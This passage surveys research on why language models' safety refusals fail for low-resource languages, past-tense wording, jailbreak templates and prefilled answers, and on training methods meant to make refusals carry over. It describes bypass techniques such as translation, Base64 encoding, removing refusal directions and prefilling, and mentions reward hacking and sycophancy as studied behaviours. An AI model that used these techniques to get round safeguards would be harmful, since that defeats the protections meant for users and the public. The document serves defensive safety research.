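Rashad Aziz, Ikhlasul Akmal Hanif and Fajri Koto used this kind of score to study translated requests in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each made up more than 1% of the archive, and the seven medium-resource languages each made up 0.1% to 1%. The six low-resource languages, each below 0.1%, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

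Three open models received 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each language. The table shows the percentage they refused.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

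The average harm gap fell from about 87 points in the high-resource languages to 34 in the low-resource ones.

The researchers then computed v from prompts in the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most languages had values above 0.85, and even the lowest were far above chance. In several languages, the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts well even though the model refused few of the harmful ones.

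But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average. Suppose that harmful prompts in English score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and a model refuses anything above 5. If harmful prompts in Khmer score about 4 and harmless ones about 1, the harmful prompts still score higher, but the model answers both. A cut-off of 2.5 for Khmer would make the model refuse the harmful prompts and still answer the harmless ones.

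Aziz and colleagues tested this idea by moving the cut-off. A classifier based on v often became more accurate with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language. They then built a stronger classifier that combined ten directions from the high-resource languages. They also added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to its training data.

A better classifier doesn't make a model refuse, so the method used the classifier's labels to change the model's activations. It added the vector v when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed v when the label was harmless. The model's weights did not change. The table shows the average harm gap in the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

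| Model | Unmodified | Classifier trained on high-resource languages only | With 32 + 32 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the extra examples, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The method therefore recovered about half of the difference from the high-resource languages. Llama's gap shrank when the classifier had no examples in the target language, so the cut-off did not transfer from other languages.

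The remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled as harmless 94% of the harmful prompts that still got through. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of such prompts as harmful, but adding v had not made the model refuse. Qwen did worst in Amharic, where the classifier recognised 84% of the harmful prompts but the model still failed to refuse about 62% of those.

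These results are good evidence that the models had some information about harm in the low-resource languages, but weaker evidence that they recognised the harm and then failed to act on it. The judge was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant responses as non-refusals, so some of Qwen's failures to refuse in Amharic may reflect poor Amharic rather than harmful compliance. The prompts were also machine translated, and if some lost part of the harm in translation, their scores should be lower.

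The high AUC values might also reflect the subject or style of the prompts. A test on IndoSafety, a collection of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited, partly addresses this concern. The classifiers missed only about 5% of those prompts, but the harmless prompts still came from the original collection. Errors were concentrated in subjects such as privacy and misleading information. Aziz and colleagues note that these requests are worded less directly than many requests about weapons or crime, which suggests that v may depend partly on surface cues. A better test would use harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in subject and wording.

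### Where the language studies conflict

The prompts came from an extended version of PolyRefuse, a collection in 14 languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who created PolyRefuse, had explained the failures differently in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They computed a direction from English prompts and found that removing it raised compliance in every language, from Arabic to Yoruba. In the three models they tested further, directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance close to or above 90%. These models therefore seem to use much the same mechanism to refuse in all of these languages.

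Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. If refusal works the same way in every language, something else must cause this difference. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to weak recognition of harm, because harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated outside English in their analysis, which weakened the signal for refusal. Aziz and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete, because they found separation in languages where refusals had failed.

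Anastasiia Ivanova extended the comparison to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using Qwen2.5 14B. Her results on separation look closer to those of Wang and colleagues. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model complied with and the silhouette score, which measures separation on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Language | Compliance (%) | Silhouette score |
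|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 |

Part of the conflict may come from the measures. A silhouette score compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group, normally using all the activations, while AUC uses only the position along v. Suppose there are 1,000 activations, each varying randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them averages 4 higher for harmful prompts. The AUC along that activation would be 0.998, but the silhouette score would be only about 0.004, because random differences in the other 999 would account for nearly all of the distance between prompts. A low silhouette score is therefore compatible with a clear signal of harm. Calculating both measures from the same activations would show how much of the disagreement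 is real.

The studies also used different languages and models. Yoruba is the only low-resource language they share, and Aziz and colleagues did not test Bashkir or Tajik, where Ivanova found the weakest separation.

The studies also disagree about whether a direction taken from any language works in the others. Wang and colleagues took theirs from languages in which the models usually refused, and concluded that the effect did not depend on how well resourced the language was. Ivanova also took directions from Bashkir and Tajik, in which Qwen rarely refused. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English, which was 5.9% afterward.

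In Ivanova's tests, removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, where removing the Bashkir direction raised it to 44%. She concludes that neither direction reliably affects refusals in any language she tested. Both are much weaker than the English direction, but two of these three effects are large. The Bashkir direction also matched the English one better in later layers than in the layer she tested, so her test may have missed part of the signal.

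In Ivanova's study, adding the English refusal direction reduced Qwen's compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model could refuse in these languages. Adding v also restored some refusals in the study by Aziz and colleagues. But Ivanova gives no matching figures for harmless prompts, and adding a refusal direction tends to make models refuse those too. Weak recognition therefore remains a plausible explanation for Bashkir and Tajik, but a complete lack of recognition is unlikely in the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested.

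### Languages and tenses

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may generalise better across languages than across tenses because models represent a request similarly in different languages but have to represent each tense differently. They did not test this idea.

Refusals carry over to some languages better than others. Refusal directions are similar in widely used languages, but harm scores fall in languages with less text, and the directions from Bashkir and Tajik differ greatly from the English one. In GPT-4, refusals also failed to carry over to Zulu.

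The argument about tenses doesn't show that changing the tense changes the harm score. A model needs to distinguish "How do people fix taps?" from "How did people fix taps?", so its activations must differ, but they can differ without changing the score. In the earlier example with two activations, v was (0.6, 0.8) and a prompt at (3, 4) scored 5.0. If the past tense moved the prompt to (3.8, 3.4), its score would still be 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 5.0, because the move is at right angles to v and only movement along v affects the score.

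*Mood Matters* also suggests that refusals can carry over from one tense to another, because training a model to refuse orders helped almost as much with past-tense questions as with present-tense ones.

A direct test would compare harm scores for the same requests phrased as present-tense and past-tense questions, along with matched harmless questions. If the model recognizes harm only weakly in the past tense, the scores of harmful and harmless past-tense questions should overlap. If it recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse, the two sets of scores should stay separate, though perhaps at a lower level. If the scores didn't change between tenses, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, for example in training that treats history as an acceptable subject. The test would have to leave out requests that become less harmful in the past tense, since their scores should fall anyway.

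### Identically trained models with different failures

If gaps in the safety data determined which prompts break a model, two models trained on the same safety data should break on nearly the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this is true.

The researchers took three models pretrained on each of 25 data sets. The three differed only in the random seed, which set the model's starting weights and the order of its data. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models with one billion parameters each. Every model answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often each prompt got something other than a refusal.

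They compared these rates between pairs of models and corrected the correlations for the noise from having only 20 responses. The last column covers the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, and shows the share that the other model also failed to refuse at least that often.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable failures shared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0 |
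| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9 |
| Neither the run nor the data set | 0.779 | 58.7 |

Repeating the safety training barely changed which prompts a model failed on. Repeating the pretraining changed this much more, even with the same data, and using different data added little to the effect. Because of small differences in computation, even repeating one pretraining run from its original seed produced models that matched the original only slightly better (0.844 on average) than models from other seeds did. The failures therefore seem to depend on the particular pretraining run, including chance differences within it.

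Safety training must therefore build on differences that pretraining has already left in the model. Safety training does set the rough position of the boundary between refusing and answering, since models from different runs still agree at 0.811. But many boundaries that differ in detail fit the same refusal examples, and the pretraining run strongly influences which one the model learns. Gaps in coverage can explain why failures are possible, but not fully which prompts fail.

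Whether a model refuses a particular request in a particular wording depends especially on its training run. In 1,212 of the prompts, one of 91 jailbreak templates surrounds one of 300 harmful requests, so Chang and colleagues could estimate how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse. When they subtracted both effects, leaving only what was specific to each pairing of template and request, the gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Zhou and colleagues' results on ordinary paraphrases also pointed to particular pairings of request and wording, which differed from model to model.

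How often a model failed depended most on its pretraining data set, which accounted for 49% of the variation in average failure rates. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the data set's share runs from 12% to 70%.

If developers pretrain a new model from scratch and test it on an old list of violations, some of the old failures may have disappeared by chance, and new ones may have appeared on prompts that nobody has tested. The most effective of the 91 templates for one model was also the most effective for the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

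These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the prompts were jailbreaks, not the paired transformations used to test the refusal relation. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, putting the average failure rate at 52.8%. The researchers corrected this to 27.8% after checking a sample by hand. When they labelled 1,200 responses from four models themselves, models from the same run still agreed more closely than models from different runs, so judge error doesn't explain the main result. A second set of safety data produced almost the same difference. It is unknown whether the difference would be as large in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

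### Two meanings of "shallow"

People often call safety training shallow, but they can mean two things. One is that refusals depend on the form of the request, so rewording or translating it can prevent them. The other is that the training mostly affects the first few tokens of the response.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use the second meaning in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied safety-trained and pretrained-only versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The safety-trained versions began more than 96% of their responses to harmful instructions with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

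Those openings greatly reduce harmful responses even without safety training. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. Forcing its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the pretrained Gemma model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can therefore appear safe even if training changes little except how its responses begin.

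To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the two versions' predictions at each token. They used the KL divergence,

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the probability that the trained version gives to a possible next token, q is the probability from the pretrained version, and the sum covers all possible tokens. It is 0 when the predictions are identical. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part became longer.

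The usual training methods may explain why models have trouble stopping once they have begun a harmful answer. People who write example responses rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

How far the effect extends into a response varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of a response was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a staged one. Even standard training therefore had some effect beyond the opening.

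A model can also continue writing a harmful response while it contains a strong internal signal of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal becomes easier to read as the response gets longer. When researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, the signal is much clearer in those tokens than in the response's own.

Evidence that refusals depend on how a request is worded is not evidence that safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer, or vice versa. A model could refuse a request in every language and tense but continue a harmful answer once someone had started it, while another could stop partway through any harmful answer in English but fail to recognise the same request in Zulu. Qi and colleagues tested plain harmful instructions without rewording or translating them, so their results don't show whether refusals depend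 on form. Paired tests usually record whether a model refused, not how its predictions changed from token to token, so they can't show how far into an answer the effect of safety training extends.

Some tests change both how the request looks and how the response begins. In *Jailbroken*, GPT-4 gave more harmful answers to Base64 requests when the prompt also asked for the reply in Base64. That instruction changes both, so the increase could come from either kind of shallowness.

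## Training methods meant to make refusals carry over

Adding Zulu translations to a model's refusal training may make it refuse harmful requests in Zulu without making it refuse them in Hmong, Morse code or the past tense. To show that a training method generalises, researchers have to test it on transformations they left out of training. They also have to check that the model still answers harmless requests.

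Many studies test only whether refusals carry over to new requests in a form the model has already trained on. For example, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense refusals showed only that the model could learn to refuse new past-tense requests.

### Why published transformations wear out

Suppose a model complies with 30% of the harmful requests in a benchmark of ten transformations, and compliance falls to 2% after the developer adds examples of all ten to the training data. The model may have learned to recognise harm in any form, or only in those ten formats, and either would explain the 2% result. The developer can tell which by testing an eleventh transformation that wasn't in the training data, because compliance with it would stay near 30% if the model had learned only the ten.

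GPT-4's results in mid-2023 look like the second case. It refused nearly all harmful requests encoded in Base64, an attack researchers had already publicised, but answered about half of those translated into Zulu.

Researchers who train their own models can train on all but one transformation, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each transformation. Outsiders don't know what is in a commercial model's training data, so they have to keep some transformations private or invent new ones. Other researchers can't check a private test, and its results become less reliable if the developer keeps adjusting a model until it scores better on the test.

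### Adding transformed examples

The simplest method is to translate or reword harmful requests, pair each one with a safe response and add the pairs to the supervised fine-tuning data.

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method as a baseline for their own, self-distillation. They trained models on requests from XSafety in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages with MultiJail. The table shows the percentage of responses from Llama 3 8B that were unsafe or invalid. The last column is for self-distillation.

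| Test language | In training? | Original model | Fine-tuned on safe responses | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4 | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Italian | No | 22.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Korean | No | 17.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Javanese | No | 39.4 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Swahili | No | 69.5 | 50.8 | 4.1 |

Fine-tuning on safe responses helped in several languages that were not in the training data, but much less in Swahili. In another model, Qwen3 8B, it reduced the rate in Korean from 13.3% to 5.7% but raised it in Javanese from 19.7% to 35.9%.

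The training also lowered Llama's score on MMMLU, a multilingual exam with four options per question, from 48.2% to 17.7%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Some of its apparent safety may therefore come from a general loss of usefulness.

### Self-distillation across languages

Standard refusal training has no term that links a request to its translation. Multilingual self-distillation adds one by using two copies of the same model, called the teacher and the student:

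1. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher receives the same request in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The English version makes a refusal more likely.
3. One copy writes a response. In the "on-policy" version, shown in the table, the student writes it. In the "off-policy" version, the teacher does.
4. At each token of the response, the training program compares the two copies' predictions for the next token. It then adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's, whose weights stay fixed.

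The program measures the difference between the predictions with the KL divergence and gives each token a weight:

weight = teacher's confidence × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives the preferred token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student gives it a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on tokens where the teacher's confidence is high and the student gives the preferred token a low probability. Without these weights, Llama's average rate of unsafe or invalid responses over the ten languages was 3.3% instead of 2.0%.

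Self-distillation reduced Llama's combined rate of unsafe and invalid responses to about 5% or less in all six languages left out of training. It worked less well for Qwen3 8B in Swahili, where the off-policy version reduced the rate from 94.9% to 63.8%. Invalid responses made up 57.1 points of the 63.8% and unsafe responses made up 6.7, so the main problem was that the model wrote poor Swahili.

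The method thus passes the held-out test for languages, at least in Llama. Qin and colleagues also found that Llama's exam score didn't change. But exam questions don't resemble harmful requests, and the main results don't include refusal rates for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This omission matters because a cruder version of the method lowered Llama's exam score to 18.6%. In that version, the researchers gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and the reasoning instruction.

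Self-distillation doesn't require written responses, which cost an estimated $650 for the fine-tuning baseline, but it does require good translations of the requests and a model that already refuses them in English.

### Training the pathways that languages share

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, also transfer refusals from English, but they change only a small part of the model. They first find neurons (single units within a layer) that contribute strongly to refusals of harmful requests but not to answers to ordinary ones. They then link neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one changes the other. These links form a safety pathway for each language. The shared pathway is the part of a language's pathway that is also in the English one.

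To test whether shared pathways affect refusals, the researchers replaced the activity of the neurons in those pathways with their average activity on harmless requests. In Qwen3 8B, the rate of harmful compliance with translated AdvBench requests rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. When they did the same to an equal number of random pathways, the rate was 32.3%.

The researchers translated harmful English requests and their safe responses into other languages. They then fine-tuned the models on all the versions but changed only the parameters tied to the English pathway, 0.5% to 0.7% of the total. Recalibrating a model's internal harm signal, by contrast, changes none of its weights.

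The researchers ran a leave-one-out test on Gemma 2 9B. For each of five languages, they trained the model without that language and then tested it in that language. The table shows the rate of harmful compliance on MultiJail, in per cent.

| Language left out | Before training | After training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.0 | 7.3 |
| Korean | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Afrikaans | 4.4 | 2.9 |
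| Hungarian | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Nepali | 13.7 | 2.9 |
| Average | 10.1 | 3.9 |

Compliance fell in every language, so the refusals carried over. How far it fell is less certain, because the paper gives the untrained model's compliance rate in Bengali as 13.0% in one place and 20.3% in another.

A harder test is to train on English alone. This reduced Gemma's average on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding the translations reduced it further, to 2.3%. Qwen3 8B's rate was 23.4% after training on English alone and 8.3% with translations. The paper gives two rates for the untrained model, 15.2% and 28.1%, over somewhat different sets of languages, so it is unclear whether training on English alone helped or harmed the model.

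The choice of pathways may not explain Gemma's gains. The researchers also tried LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model. Gemma's rate on MultiJail was 2.5% with either method, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 5.9% with LoRA and 5.0% with pathway training. Only Qwen did much better with pathway training, at 8.3% against 24.9% with LoRA. The researchers didn't run a leave-one-out test of LoRA, so it might carry over to new languages just as well.

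Miao and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. Gemma therefore meets both halves of the standard for held-out languages, although XSTest is in English and doesn't measure whether the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests in Bengali or Nepali.

### Consistency training

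Consistency training trains a model to keep refusing a request when the request's form changes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions on Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

The version that works on outputs, called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), begins by collecting the model's own response y to a plain prompt. It then trains the model to give the same response to altered versions of that prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as

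loss = −Σ log p(y | x′)

where the sum covers the altered prompts x′. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the current model supplies the target response. If the developer changes the safety policy and retrains the model to follow it, the new targets will reflect the new policy, whereas a fixed set of refusals would go out of date.

The researchers altered harmful requests by adding role-play instructions, prefixes or suffixes, or by hiding them in a long list of harmless requests. They built the training set from pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one. It contained 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

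Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to match those on the plain one. It compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable. A translated or encoded request may share only an end marker with the original, so ACT would have little to match, while BCT doesn't need the prompts to share any tokens.

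BCT reduced harmful compliance in Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. Averaged over ClearHarm and a second set, the rate was 5.7% after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But the BCT model answered 75.5% of the harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% for the ACT model. Irpan and colleagues describe the drop from BCT as substantial. They expect adding harmless examples to the training data would help, but didn't test this.

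The test used both seen and unseen jailbreaks, and the main results combine them, so those results don't show how well BCT carries over to unseen ones. The alterations also added text to the request instead of translating or encoding it. On this evidence, BCT meets neither half of the standard, although a separate score for the unseen jailbreaks might show that it meets the first.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner held-out test in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. A list of biographical facts about a person can lead a model to adopt that person's identity and attitudes. The researchers trained Gemma 3 27B with facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 people and characters, 43 of whom were not in the training data. BCT stopped the model from adopting any of the identities and didn't worsen its responses when the facts were about harmless figures. This shows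 that the training generalises within one kind of alteration.

They also found some transfer between problems. Training on jailbreaks with BCT reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. But when they trained a model to avoid distressed-sounding replies after repeated rejection, the methods that match internal activity made those replies worse and led the model to refuse fewer harmful requests.

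Consistency training also depends on the model responding well to the plain prompt. If the model answers a harmful request in plain English, BCT will teach it to answer the altered versions too. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data to prevent this. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 models with bad habits already built in. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but increased sycophancy.

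### Reasoning over a written policy

A written safety policy applies to a request in any language or tense, so a model that works out its answer from the policy might need fewer training examples of each form. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method based on this idea that trains a model to reason explicitly over written safety specifications before it answers.

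OpenAI trained its o1 models this way. Past-tense questions are the closest thing to a held-out test of these models, though outsiders don't know whether the training data included such questions. According to both language-model judges, the two models complied with at least half of the harmful requests within 20 attempts, so they had clearly not learned to apply the policy reliably to past-tense questions.

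Reasoning by itself doesn't seem to make models safer. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 with "thinking" mode off and on, without changing the weights. Thinking raised the rate of unsafe final answers at every size. The rate rose most in the second-smallest model, from 31.7% to 40.8%, and least in the largest, where the change from 18.3% to 20.0% could be due to chance.

Training for reasoning may have a similar effect. OLMo 3 7B, an open model, has one version tuned for reasoning and another for ordinary instructions. The reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, and the instruction version to 3.9%. The two versions also had different training data, so reasoning may not be the cause.

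### Restoring refusals in a reasoning model

Latif and colleagues then tried to restore refusals in VibeThinker-3B, a small model tuned for reasoning. They used only 30 training prompts, half of them harmful, and repeated the following steps 300 times:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add small random changes to the weights of each.
2. Have each copy answer ten of the prompts, with a system message telling it to decide whether the request is safe before answering.
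3. Score the responses with Claude Opus 4.8.
4. Move the model's weights towards the changes that scored well, while pulling them back towards their original values.

For harmless requests, more helpful answers scored higher. For harmful requests, the answer counted for three quarters of the score and the visible reasoning for one quarter, because a model can refuse after writing harmful details in its reasoning. A refusal with moderately harmful reasoning (3 on a scale of 1 to 5) would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 out of 1.

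The researchers removed the system message for testing. On 200 new harmful requests, unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below the 10.5% for the model VibeThinker was made from. Its score on a set of maths problems barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.5%. These results come from a single training run, and the same Claude model scored both the training and the test.

The harmful training prompts were unaltered, so SORRY-Bench's 20 mutations serve as held-out transformations. Compliance fell from 38.5% to 19.0% on the original requests and from 29.0% to 14.3% on average over the mutations. Both rates roughly halved, which suggests the improvement carried over. But the researchers warn that their settings for the two models may not have matched exactly. They also couldn't measure over-refusal, because 15 of their 32 harmless test prompts were in the training set.

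The mutation audit also covered small open models. The table shows compliance in per cent.

| Model | Original requests | Writing styles | Persuasion | Encodings | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.2 | 34.2 | 88.4 | 2.5 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6 | 39.0 | 88.0 | 1.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 58.6 | 61.9 | 97.1 | 0.9 | 32.6 |
| VibeThinker-3B, restored | 19.0 | 17.6 | 15.7 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

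Qwen3 complied with 58.6% of the plain requests, so it probably didn't recognise and refuse nearly all the encoded ones. Latif and colleagues caution that low compliance under a cipher may mean that the model failed to decode the request or carry out the task. Their scoring could also miss harmful answers, because a program runs every reply through the decoder before the judge reads it. If a model gave a harmful answer to an encoded request in plain English, the decoder would turn the answer into nonsense and the judge would count it as non-compliance.

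The Tülu 3 checkpoints show why tests of these methods need to include harmless requests. When requests were written in lookalike letters, later training improved the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests without raising refusals of harmful ones.

### Checking the answer instead

A user can disguise a request in many ways, but the reply has to be readable to the user, so checking outputs may be easier than training refusals for every form of input. A developer can run a second model that checks each reply and blocks harmful ones. Llama Guard, for example, caught far more harmful Caesar cipher text when it checked GPT-4o's replies than when it checked the encoded messages.

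A user can still ask for an answer in Zulu or Base64, which the checker may not interpret correctly, so the developer may need to translate or decode replies before checking them. The checker also requires extra computation, and it delays replies because the system has to hold back text until the check is finished.

False alarms can be a bigger problem. Suppose a service sends a million replies, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a checker blocks 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It would block 900 harmful replies and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless replies for every harmful one.

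An output checker also works only where the developer controls the service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the checker. The model's safety then depends on the refusals trained into its weights, and users with enough skill can remove those too.
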